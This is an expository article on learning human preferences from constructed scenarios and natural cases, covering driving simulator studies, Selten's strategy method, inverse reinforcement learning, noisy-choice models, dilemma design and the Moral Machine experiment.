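# Learning from human behaviour in constructed scenarios and dilemmas

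## What does it mean to elicit human behaviour on demand?

Eliciting human behaviour means putting people in a situation designed for the purpose and recording their choices, actions or judgements. Psychologists and experimental economists have done this for decades. Developers of machine-learning systems do it too. A system that drives among people or does their housework needs examples of what people do and prefer, and informative examples may not arise naturally.

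The situation is a *constructed scenario*, which can be anything from a two-line written dilemma to a staged accident on a test track. A *natural case* is a situation that someone records but nobody designed. The *learner* is the system that trains on records of either kind.

Researchers who want records of human behaviour often accept both natural and constructed cases. In *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) asked colleagues for data on more than a thousand real people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple circumstances, to test ideas for deducing human preferences. Some suggested natural cases, namely eBay bids, elections and online poker. Others suggested the ultimatum game, a situation created by experimenters in which one person proposes how to split a sum and another accepts or refuses.

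### Two ways to learn how someone drives

One way to learn to predict how a person drives is to fit the person's own car with instruments and wait. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), an American project, did this. According to *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, from the Transportation Research Board (TRB), more than 3,500 volunteers aged 16 to 98 took part, most of them for one to two years, while the equipment logged speed, braking, lane position and video.

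Nearly all of what the SHRP 2 naturalistic driving study recorded was ordinary driving. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that a dozen algorithms searched 5,512,900 trip files for signs of trouble, and that manual checking left 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or roughly one event for every 1,300 trips. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* gives higher counts, with over 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes in more than 32 million miles, but that is still only about one event every 3,600 miles. A researcher who wanted to know what drivers do when a child runs into the road would have to rely on a few of those events happening to involve a child.

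The other method is to stage a child running into the road. Abele, Haustein and Møller (2018), in *Young drivers' perception of adult and child pedestrians in potential street-crossing situations*, put 65 men aged 18 to 24 in a driving simulator. When the car was fifty metres away, a pedestrian ran towards a ball on the far side of the street, stepped off the pavement and stopped after two metres. The pedestrian was either a child or an adult, and either in full view or behind a parked car. Each man faced 24 hazard situations in 30 to 45 minutes. The drivers kept further away from the child than from the adult, but they were driving faster when they reached the last point at which braking could have avoided a collision.

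The experiment held the street and the ball constant and changed only the pedestrian, a cleaner comparison than any amount of commuting data could have offered. But the pedestrians differed in clothing as well as age. The experimenters dressed the children in bright colours and the adults in grey, so clothing may explain some of the difference in the results. Because experimenters control everything in a constructed scenario, any detail they choose carelessly could affect the result.

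Abele and her co-authors wanted to understand drivers, but the same set-up can also supply a learner with training data. For *DISC* (2025), a dataset meant for systems that predict the paths of nearby cars, 110 people drove through simulated pre-crash situations and produced 1,205 recorded trajectories. Its makers used simulation because data from real roads consist mostly of normal driving. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) notes that simulated datasets have variety but often lack authentic behaviour, while real-world datasets are realistic but contain few dangerous moments.

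### Kinds of scenario

Constructed scenarios range from written hypotheticals, which only sketch a situation, to setups that are nearly real. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) gave volunteers a story about parents who are going back to work and ordering a robot nanny from a website. The story breaks off while the parents are looking through attributes such as personality, skin colour and gender, and the volunteer writes the rest. A story like this is useful early on, when the designer does not yet know which considerations people will bring up.

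In a forced choice, participants must pick one of the given outcomes and cannot invent another. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A forced choice is hardly more realistic than a story, since it is still words or pictures on a screen, but it makes people commit to an answer, and thousands of them can answer the same question. Liao and Muller see stories and forced choices as stages of one process, in which researchers first use open stories to find out what matters, then use well-defined scenarios to collect decisions for a system to learn from.

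Games played for real money add consequences to an artificial setting. In one version of the trust game, two players each start with 10 units of money. The first may keep the 10 or hand them over, in which case the second receives 50 and decides how much to send back.

In a simulator or in virtual reality, participants act physically and under time pressure. For *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events*, Coley, Wesley and colleagues (2008) used a simulator built from a real Honda Civic, with a motion system in place of the engine and screens filling 210 degrees of the driver's view. In one trial, which would be hard to run on a real motorway, a sign gantry partly collapsed 150 or 200 metres ahead, and 24 drivers were free to brake, steer or do nothing. Those who braked took an average of 1.53 seconds to do so.

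The last method is the staged physical task, with real objects and a real vehicle. Coley and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers rolled a large barrel in front of unsuspecting drivers, or opened the door of a parked car as the drivers approached. On a test track, another team let drivers complete three uneventful laps behind a lead vehicle, then propelled a foam replica of a car into their path on the fourth. Each step towards realism tends to cost more per response, and only experiments can show whether it also brings behaviour closer to real life.

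### Kinds of response

The designer also chooses what form the person's response takes. After a household robot cleans a table, its owner might choose between two ways of cleaning, rate the job from 1 to 10, or clean the table themselves while the robot records. The last of these is a *demonstration*, a recorded sequence of actions by a person carrying out a task. In a correction, the person improves on what the robot did, for instance by pushing its arm clear of a vase. The owner can give any other feedback as free text, including general instructions such as "always use the special cleaner on this wood".

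In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of response across ten simulated tasks. Descriptions of which features are good or bad generally led to the best results, though demonstrations did better on one swimming task. Software generated the responses, so the result concerns how much information each kind can carry, and not how well real people would supply it.

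Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate feedback that people volunteer from feedback they give on request, a distinction that matters more for elicitation on demand. A user who clicks "thumbs up" unprompted has chosen when to give feedback, probably because the answer was unusually good, and everyone else's silence is hard to interpret. A designer who poses the question knows which cases people saw and can account statistically for how those cases were selected.

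### What the learner is after

The simplest thing to learn from a driver's behaviour is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each state. The state might be "child at the kerb, 50 km/h, wet road" and the action "brake gently". A policy can also be probabilistic, so that in this state the driver brakes nine times in ten. Copying a policy from examples is called *imitation learning*. It works without a theory of why the driver brakes, so it offers little guidance in states unlike any in the examples.

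A more ambitious target is the *reward function*, a numerical score over states or outcomes that represents what the person wants. It might give a large penalty for hitting a pedestrian, a small one for arriving late and a smaller one still for an uncomfortable jolt. Once a learner has the scores, it can work out good actions for situations no one demonstrated. The usual argument for learning the scores from people is that writing them by hand is surprisingly hard, even for chores like clearing a table. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to pursue it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

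Inverse reinforcement learning does not require constructed scenarios. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method's largest published application used 110 million real Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice suits this approach because people choose routes constantly and in many different situations.

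Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring them "inherently ill-posed". A driver who slows down outside a school may care about children, fear a fine or dislike speed bumps, and all three motives produce the same policy on that street. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of the available kind could single out the true reward function. A designer can try to separate the motives, for example by simulating the same school without the speed camera.

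### The noisy-choice model

People do not always pick what they prefer. They misjudge distances or get bored, and on another day the same person may decide differently. A learner that took every choice as proof of a preference would soon run into contradictions. Most work in this field therefore assumes a *noisy-choice model*: people choose the better option more often the larger its advantage, but not always. For two options A and B, with u(A) and u(B) as the value of each to the person,

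P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(A) − u(B))))

where b measures how reliably the person's choices follow those values. At b = 0 the person is tossing a coin. As b grows, the better option wins almost every time.

Suppose a driver can brake for a child at the kerb, which is worth 2 to the driver, or hold speed and steer wide, which is worth 1. Braking then has an advantage of 1. If b, the driver's reliability, is also 1, the probability of braking is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the driver brakes in about 73 of 100 encounters. If b is 3, the figure rises to about 95. The learner runs this calculation in reverse. From 73 brakings and 27 swerves, it infers an advantage of about 1 if it assumes that b is 1, or about one half if it assumes that b is 2. From choices between two options, the learner can therefore estimate only the combination of preference strength and reliability, and it has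 to fix one to estimate the other.

Economists call the formula the logit model and trace it to work that Daniel McFadden published in 1973. Machine-learning papers call it the softmax, Bradley–Terry or Boltzmann model. The fields disagree about where the noise comes from. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, each person picks the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything the person sees. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula for someone who settles for an option that is good enough on average. A learner should aim to do better than the person did if the noise is error, but "correcting" the noise would be a mistake if it reflects something the observer missed.

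Jeon and colleagues also show that the model applies to several kinds of behaviour. A comparison is a choice between two presented options. A demonstration is a choice from all the courses of action the person could have taken, and switching a robot off is a choice not to let it continue. Interpreting a choice requires knowing what the alternatives were, and outside a comparison this usually involves guesswork. A driver who failed to swerve may have considered swerving and rejected it, or may never have thought of it. Constructed scenarios with listed options largely remove this guesswork, which is a good reason to accept their artificiality.

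### Selten's strategy method

Asking people how they would behave in situations that have not happened has a clear precedent in experimental economics. In 1967 the German economist Reinhard Selten was looking for a better way to study how people reason in games. Until then, participants had played and written down a reason for each move. Selten had them play first to get to know the game, then write a complete strategy stating what they would do in every situation that might arise, including rare ones. In machine learning, this is called a policy, and Selten obtained it by asking participants for it instead of inferring it from their play.

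Today's *strategy method* is simpler and usually skips the practice stage. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) illustrates how the method yields more data. In one game, the first player could either end the game with 550 units for each player or pass the decision to the second player, who chose either 750 for the first player and 375 for themselves, or 400 each. Only five of the 66 first players passed, so the experimenters would have had five observations if they had waited for second players to face the decision. They got 66 because they asked all the second players in advance what they would choose.

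Those answers are conditional, and people may answer "what would you do if" with less emotion than they would act. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the strategy method with ordinary play. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine gave mixed results. The gaps could be large when emotions were strong. In one game where punishment cost little, 42 percent of players punished a selfish move just after experiencing it, but none did so when deciding in advance. In the trust game described above, second players returned an average of 12.6 units in live play and 7.4 under the strategy method. Yet in every surveyed case where a change in the game had an effect under the strategy method, it also had one in live play. This evidence suggests that the method is better for identifying what increases punishment than for predicting how much people will punish.

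People also change their stated strategies as they learn how well those strategies perform. In *How to play (3 × 3)-games*, Selten, Abbink and colleagues (2003) asked participants for a strategy that could play any two-person game with three options per player. They ran the strategies against each other in five tournaments, with 500,000 games for every pair. Some games had a stable outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better by changing only their own move. In those games, the strategies reached a stable outcome 51 percent of the time in the first tournament and 74 percent in the last.

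Elicitation for a machine learner also usually proceeds in rounds. In each round, designers pose scenarios, record the responses, train the learner on them, and test it on situations it wasn't trained on. Designers then use the results to choose new scenarios, though software can also do this. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), an algorithm generated hypothetical behaviour for a user to rate, which exposed flaws in the learned reward function before any agent acted on it.

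## Why not wait for cases to arise naturally?

Recording what people do anyway requires no simulator and avoids the question of whether participants would have behaved differently in real life, so a designer who stages scenarios instead needs a reason. The usual reasons are that informative cases are rare, that common cases fail to separate rival explanations of behaviour, and that some cases are too dangerous to wait for. All three are sound, but each applies less widely than it first seems.

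### Rare cases

Suppose a case comes up with probability p in each observation, independently of the others. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

observations when p is small. A case that arises on one trip in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trips. One example is seldom enough, though. For a 95 percent chance of ten examples, the observer needs about 157,000 trips. A hundred examples, which would give a rough idea of how often people brake and how often they swerve, take more than a million.

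Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a search for unusual situations, such as furniture on the road or a car cutting in, through 6,391,012 miles of logs from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,100 searched. That figure combines eleven broad categories, so any particular event, such as a scooter falling over in front of the car, is far rarer. Fatal events are rarer still, at about one per 100 million miles for human drivers, according to Liu and Feng (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. At that rate, it takes about 300 million miles of driving to have a 95 percent chance of recording one.

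Rare events are also hard to learn from once the data have been collected. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections computed from individual examples. If only one example in 10,000 is a critical event and the rest contribute only noise, the average becomes very unreliable. In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of this average is at least 10,000 times what it would be if the learner ignored the ordinary examples. They add that the problem gets worse as systems improve, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from.

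The obvious remedy is to train mainly on the rare events, which can be filtered from ordinary driving records as well as staged. An organisation with enough cars can wait for these events to occur. According to Waymo's *The Waymo World Model* (2026), its fleet had covered nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by early 2026. At one unusual mile in 3,100, that comes to about 65,000 unusual miles. Records of those miles show what pedestrians and other motorists did, but they contain no demonstrations of what a person driving the Waymo car would have done. Rarity therefore gives small research teams, and anyone who wants to know how humans drive in emergencies, a strong reason to stage scenarios. It is a weaker reason for a large company studying other road users.

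### Common cases that settle nothing

Enough data will eventually overcome rarity, but it won't help if the cases that keep arising are ones in which the rival explanations agree. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* illustrates this with a version of the trolley problem. A consequentialist wants as few people as possible to be harmed, while a deontologist, in this example, refuses to divert the tram onto anybody, whatever the numbers. The table shows what each does for some typical numbers of people on the tracks.

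| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | diverts | diverts |
| 1 | 3 | does nothing | does nothing |
| 3 | 1 | diverts | does nothing |

Suppose that situations like the first two are common and the third almost never happens. Observing how someone handles the common ones doesn't reveal which kind of person they are. Say both kinds act on their principles 95 percent of the time, and a learner starts with even odds. In the first two situations, both kinds are equally likely to make any given choice, so after ten million observations the odds are still even. A single diversion in the third situation moves them to 19 to 1 in favour of the consequentialist.

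Real motives rarely overlap so perfectly. Under the noisy-choice model, two people who agree on which option is better may still differ in how much better they think it is, and then one of them will choose it slightly more often. A very large record of common cases could reveal this difference, but the learner could not tell whether it came from the strength of their preferences or from how reliably they choose. A designer can avoid this problem by posing the third situation.

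The two principles also conflict in real situations. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, collected dozens of examples from medicine, war, accidents and crime. In one, the head of the French biomedicine agency in 2007 has to decide whether test hospitals should adopt a new criterion of death for organ donors. It would yield more usable organs and save many patients, but a few people whom doctors might have revived would die. Very few people faced that decision, and only once, which is not enough to learn from. Körner and Deutsch got many more responses by rewriting the real events as short dilemmas and putting them to 789 participants across two studies.

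### Cases too dangerous to wait for

A learner that acts while it learns will meet a dangerous case unprepared if it waits for one to arise. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* demonstrates this in a small simulation where an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Learners that could ask the user only about places the agent had visited never found out about the trap, and the agents they trained failed 75 percent of the time. The learner that could ask about invented situations recognised every unsafe position and kept out of the trap. The users were simulated too, and the researchers chose the starting points to bring out this contrast, so the experiment shows how the failure happens but provides little evidence of how common it is.

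The method later worked in a more realistic setting. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports ten times less unsafe behaviour than ordinary trial-and-error training typically needs. Some unsafe behaviour remained because someone first has to collect records of how the environment works for the learner. The paper notes that unsafe behaviour could approach zero if those records came from tasks people were already doing.

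The same point limits the argument that waiting is dangerous, because a dashboard camera records crashes that would have happened anyway. Waiting is dangerous only when it exposes someone to a risk they would not otherwise have faced, as when a company sends out a self-driving car whose software has never encountered a vehicle coming the wrong way. Waymo now simulates such encounters, along with tornadoes, floods and a stray elephant, to test its software before its cars meet them on the road. These simulations show how the software responds, but learning how people respond still requires putting a person in a driving simulator.

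### When the learner chooses the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses a mathematical model to compare choosing tasks with waiting for them to arise. In the model, a person carries one fixed reward function from task to task, covering things like courtesy towards pedestrians. Each task adds another reward, say for parallel parking, and the person behaves optimally for the sum. The learner is given the task and its reward, but its only information about the fixed reward function is that every state has a value between −1 and 1.

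No amount of data can determine the absolute values of states in the fixed part, because adding the same amount to every state's value leaves all choices unchanged. Amin and colleagues therefore give one reference state a value of 0 and measure the others against it.

Their learner then builds a simple world in which the person, in any state except the reference state, can either stay for good or move permanently to the reference state. The learner can attach a penalty or a bonus to staying. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 to the person. With no penalty, staying is worth 0.3 and leaving is worth 0, so the person stays, and the learner infers that the value lies between 0 and 1. Next it sets a penalty of 0.5, the midpoint. The person leaves, so the value must be below 0.5. Each further task halves the remaining interval by setting the penalty at its midpoint.

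| Task | Penalty for staying | What staying is then worth | The person | The value lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.313 | −0.013 | leaves | 0.25 and 0.313 |
| 6 | 0.281 | 0.019 | stays | 0.281 and 0.313 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.003 | stays | 0.297 and 0.313 |

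The learner's estimate is the middle of the last interval, about 0.305. The interval starts with a width of 2 and each task halves it, so after k tasks the midpoint is wrong by at most 1/2^k. Six tasks leave an error of up to 0.016 and seven leave up to 0.008, so seven are enough to get below 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed for an error of at most e is O(log(1/e)), which means that it grows no faster than in proportion to log(1/e).

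Seven tasks suffice for any number of states, because the learner can search all the states at the same time with a separate penalty for each. But each demonstration records what the person would do from every state, much like the complete strategies Selten asked his participants to write, so with a thousand states, seven demonstrations contain seven thousand choices.

The proof also assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the person had stayed by accident in task 2, the learner would have searched between 0.5 and 1 from then on and ended up with about 0.51. Mistakes are also most likely near the point of indifference, where most of the search takes place. In task 7 the advantage of staying is only 0.003, so a fairly reliable person, with a b of 3 in the noisy-choice model, would stay only 50.2 percent of the time. The learner would have to repeat that task more than 100,000 times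 to have a 95 percent chance of reading the preference correctly.

The other large assumption is that the learner can set any task. A researcher can pay people to take a slower route and vary the payment, but cannot vary how much they care about not hitting a pedestrian. In the earlier *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) got a similar logarithmic result by changing where actions lead and leaving rewards alone, which is sometimes easier to arrange.

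### When nature chooses the tasks

In the other half of the comparison, tasks come from "nature", meaning anything outside the learner's control, including an opponent who picks the least helpful tasks. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best possible one by more than e, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates what to do. Otherwise the person stays silent.

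A learner that waits for cases to arise naturally may never identify the reward function. If the same task comes up every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration without making a mistake and never find out why the person acts that way.

Amin and colleagues could nevertheless put a limit on the number of mistakes. Their learner keeps track of a region that contains the true reward function, in the shape of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), and acts on the candidate at its centre. After a mistake, the demonstration lets the learner discard everything on one side of a cut through the centre. It then draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around the remainder. With d unknown values, each mistake divides the volume by at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))). The cuts never remove a small neighbourhood of the true reward function, so the shrinking has to stop at some point. The learner can make at most

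2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / e)

mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/e)). For ten unknown values and an e of 0.01, the limit is about 1,570. A better algorithm might lower it, but only so far. Amin and colleagues also prove that a hostile nature can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/e), by asking about one value at a time and adjusting the task reward until the learner has an even chance of being wrong.

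The figures 1,570 and seven are not directly comparable, so they don't show that choosing the tasks is two hundred times better. Seven is a total number of demonstrations, while 1,570 is the maximum number of mistakes over an unlimited number of tasks, most of which may go well. Years could pass between mistakes. The meaning of e also changes, from an error in the estimated value of a state to a loss from acting badly. The learner that chose its tasks ends up knowing what to do in tasks it has never seen, whereas the other is only guaranteed to make a limited number of mistakes, with a scratched bumper and a dead pedestrian counting as one mistake each.

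Recent work has made waiting look more promising, at least in theory. In a closely related problem, the learner recommends an option in every round and then sees the option the person considers best. The guarantees for early methods weakened as the rounds went on. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, proved that the total expected loss can stay below a constant times √d however many rounds there are, and that no method can improve on √d. The constant is about two million, though Sakaue did not try to reduce it. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, showed that the number of mistakes is finite when the best option always beats the others by some minimum margin. Both results assume that the person's choice is exactly optimal, as Amin and colleagues did. They are encouraging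 for a learner that only has to perform well in the cases that arise, but neither guarantees that it will know what the person wants when something new happens.

Amin and colleagues also found a use for constructed situations when the tasks arise naturally. They considered a person who demonstrates a single run through the task instead of a complete policy. If that person started from the beginning, they might never run into the kind of trouble the learner had, and the demonstration would be useless. The person has to start from the state in which the learner went wrong, so in practice someone has to recreate that state.

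### What natural cases do better

People in natural cases have something to lose. The volunteers in the SHRP 2 study braked to protect themselves and their own cars, and no simulator fully reproduces that motive.

Natural cases also show how often each situation occurs. A learner can find out from staged emergencies how people react when a child runs into the road, but not how often children do so. Liu and Feng point out that a car that overestimates how often others behave dangerously will drive too cautiously, and one that underestimates it will fail in dangerous situations. Designers can weight their scenarios to match real frequencies, but the weights have to come from natural data.

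Counting natural cases can also show which common problems scenario designers have neglected. Psychologists' scenarios tend to involve killings and strangers. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The most common problem, found in 44 percent of posts, was doing something that a partner, relative or friend disapproves of. Over 80 percent of posts mentioned an identifiable relationship. Broken promises appeared in 9 percent, although researchers have given them little attention.

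Those proportions reflect only what people choose to post, and Reddit's users are young. Yudkin and colleagues therefore asked 510 people, selected to match the American population, to describe a time when they worried that they had been in the wrong. The frequencies of the dilemma types in this group and on Reddit correlated at 0.73, which is a close match, although accidental harm ranked first only in this group. Neither sample would contain many extreme cases, so anyone who wants to know how people respond to those still has to ask them.

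Natural cases also include situations that no designer thought of. On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights: its cars treat the junction as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before crossing. This had worked well in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that this time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day and sent requests faster than the company could handle them. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. A test with one dark junction, however realistic, would not have exposed the problem. The outage also shows a weakness in the 3/p rule, which assumes that cases arrive independently. Rare events often arrive together, so an observer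 may see none for years and then thousands in an afternoon.

Designers can combine the two methods by asking people about situations that arose naturally. Waymo did this with recordings of unusual driving from its logs. Each recording shows only the path the car took, and sometimes Waymo's own software was driving. For part of the collection, Waymo had experts look at a critical moment and score, from 0 to 10, three possible ways of driving the next five seconds. The scores therefore cover alternatives that a recording could not contain.

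## How is a dilemma built so that a choice reveals a value?

An expert who rates one way of driving 9 and another 4 has shown which is better, but not why. The better one may have been safer for a cyclist or smoother for the passengers. A designer who wants to know the reason has to build the options so that different reasons lead to different choices. In a forced-choice dilemma, this means choosing the features that might matter and making each option better on a different one.

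### Making two features conflict

Suppose a hospital has one donor organ and two patients who need it. The designer picks two features, namely how many years each patient has waited and how many years of life the transplant would add. Assume that people give each patient the score

w1 × years waiting + w2 × life-years gained

and choose the patient with the higher score. The weights w1 and w2 are positive. Doubling both would change no choice, so the answers can only reveal their ratio, w1/w2, which is the number of life-years that one year of waiting is worth.

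A patient labelled (5, 10) has waited 5 years and would gain 10 years of life. If w1 is the weight a person gives to a year of waiting and w2 the weight they give to a year of life gained, someone who prefers this patient to (2, 16) must have 5w1 + 10w2 > 2w1 + 16w2. This simplifies to 3w1 > 6w2, so w1/w2 is above 2. If the same person prefers (2, 16) to (4, 10), then 6w2 > 2w1, and the ratio is below 3. So this person counts a year of waiting as worth between two and three years of life. A choice between (4, 10) and (2, 15) would show whether the ratio is above or below 2.5.

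| Preferred patient | Other patient | What the choice implies about w1/w2 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) | (2, 16) | above 2 |
| (2, 16) | (4, 10) | below 3 |
| (6, 14) | (3, 9) | nothing |

In the last row, one patient is ahead on both features. A person will prefer that patient if 3w1 + 5w2 > 0, which is true for any positive weights. People therefore give the same answer no matter how they weigh the queue against life-years, as the consequentialist and the deontologist did in the common trolley cases.

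Real answers are noisier than this. Suppose a person's weights are 2.4 and 1, and their reliability, the b of the noisy-choice model, is 1. In each of the first two pairs, the better patient leads by 1.2 points, so the person picks that patient 77 percent of the time. Both answers match the person's weights only 59 percent of the time. Both are wrong about 5 percent of the time, which would put the ratio both below 2 and above 3. In the remaining 36 percent of cases, one answer is wrong, and the learner infers a range that is consistent but false. In the third pair, the lead is 12.2 points, so this person will almost never choose wrongly. That makes the pair useless for measuring the ratio but good for detecting people who aren't reading.

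### From one pair to a questionnaire

Once there are more than two features, the designer has to vary them independently. If every patient who has waited a long time is also a parent, the designer can't distinguish respect for the queue from concern for children, however many answers they collect. The simulator experiment that dressed children in bright colours and adults in grey had this flaw. Designers usually avoid it by drawing each feature at random. In this method, called conjoint analysis, a feature's effect is the difference between how often people choose options with it and options without it, averaged over everything else. Random draws also produce some nonsensical cases, such as a four-year-old patient with three children. The designer has to exclude these, which brings back a little of the correlation that randomising removed.

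A pilot with a few dozen people shows which dilemmas divide them. If nearly everyone makes the same choice, the dilemma will add little. An even split is more promising, but it may only mean that people understood the text differently, so it is worth asking some of them to explain their answers.

People who are bored or unsure may favour the option that is on the left or comes first. Shuffling the options' positions stops this habit from favouring any particular feature. Earlier dilemmas can also influence answers to later ones, and shuffling the order of the dilemmas stops that influence from favouring any particular feature.

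Attention checks identify people who click without reading. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked participants what day yesterday was and what they had eaten for breakfast, had them set three sliders according to a simple rule, and later asked what the survey had been about. As they had announced in advance, they excluded the 647 of 2,999 people in their main study who failed at least one check. However, a sample that loses a fifth of its members may no longer match the population it was chosen to represent.

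Finally, a designer can repeat a few dilemmas with the positions of the options swapped, as some studies of kidney allocation do, to measure how often people change their answers. Without repeats, it is hard to tell a person who wavers from one who cares about something the designer left out.

### When a language model writes the options

Options can also be written without a list of features. Chatbot developers, for example, usually have a language model write several answers to a question and ask people which is best. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad while their mother is ill. If every answer urges them to follow their ambitions, people's choices may reflect a preference for short sentences, but they can't show how much weight people give to family duty.

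Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this problem is common. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading language models. They propose generating the candidate answers jointly, so that if one leans towards a value, the others are more likely to lean away from it. Simple instructions to the model were enough to do this, and learners trained on the resulting choices better captured how people differ. The researchers used the technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains nearly 200,000 comparisons. Someone still has to decide how the answers should differ, and disagreements about anything else may remain hidden.

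### The Moral Machine

The best-known dilemmas built from features are those of the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes its design and results. Visitors saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose whether it would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included executives, homeless people, criminals, babies, dogs and cats.

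Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 covered each of six contrasts twice: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more lives and fewer. In each dilemma the software also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

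There were so many possible dilemmas that hardly anyone saw the same one twice. The design therefore covers a wide range of dilemmas but cannot show how often people would change their minds. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* puts the number of volunteers at 2.3 million. That is an average of about 17 decisions each, too few to reveal much about any individual.

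On average, people most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters survived 49 percentage points more often than old ones. One of the two groups always survived, so people saved the young about three times in four. They moderately preferred to save pedestrians who crossed legally, and had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status, for saving pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course.

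These averages hide differences between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by the pattern of their answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" cluster made up mostly of Latin American countries and places with French influence. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, with a correlation of 0.41. Individual characteristics mattered less. Nearly half a million users answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

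The volunteers were people who happened to find the website, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. The dilemmas never included the participant's own child, and they presented every character's age and fate as certain, whereas a real car would have to act on probabilities.

### Should such choices guide machines?

In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the public's strong preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues accept that a government may overrule public opinion on this, but they think it should know what that opinion is, because it will have to explain itself when a car sacrifices a child.

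Bigman and Gray doubt that the Moral Machine measured public opinion. Its users had to choose which people the car should save, so they could not say that it should treat them equally. To find out how much this mattered, Bigman and Gray randomly divided 2,352 British and American participants into two groups. In the first group, which had to choose, 87.7 percent would save women over men. In the second, which could also ask for equal treatment, 97.9 percent asked for men and women to be treated equally.

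The two figures are compatible only if many people have a leaning they don't want a car to act on. If everyone who wanted equal treatment had tossed a coin when forced to choose, at most 51 percent would have saved women. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had offered a choice between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted cars to act on it.

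In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine's creators pointed out that the options for saving one group included the word "kill", while the option for equal treatment did not. Bigman and Gray had reworded that option in a second study so that the car still decided whom to kill, but without considering personal features. Support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 percent wanted it to ignore status. On jaywalking, a small majority now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

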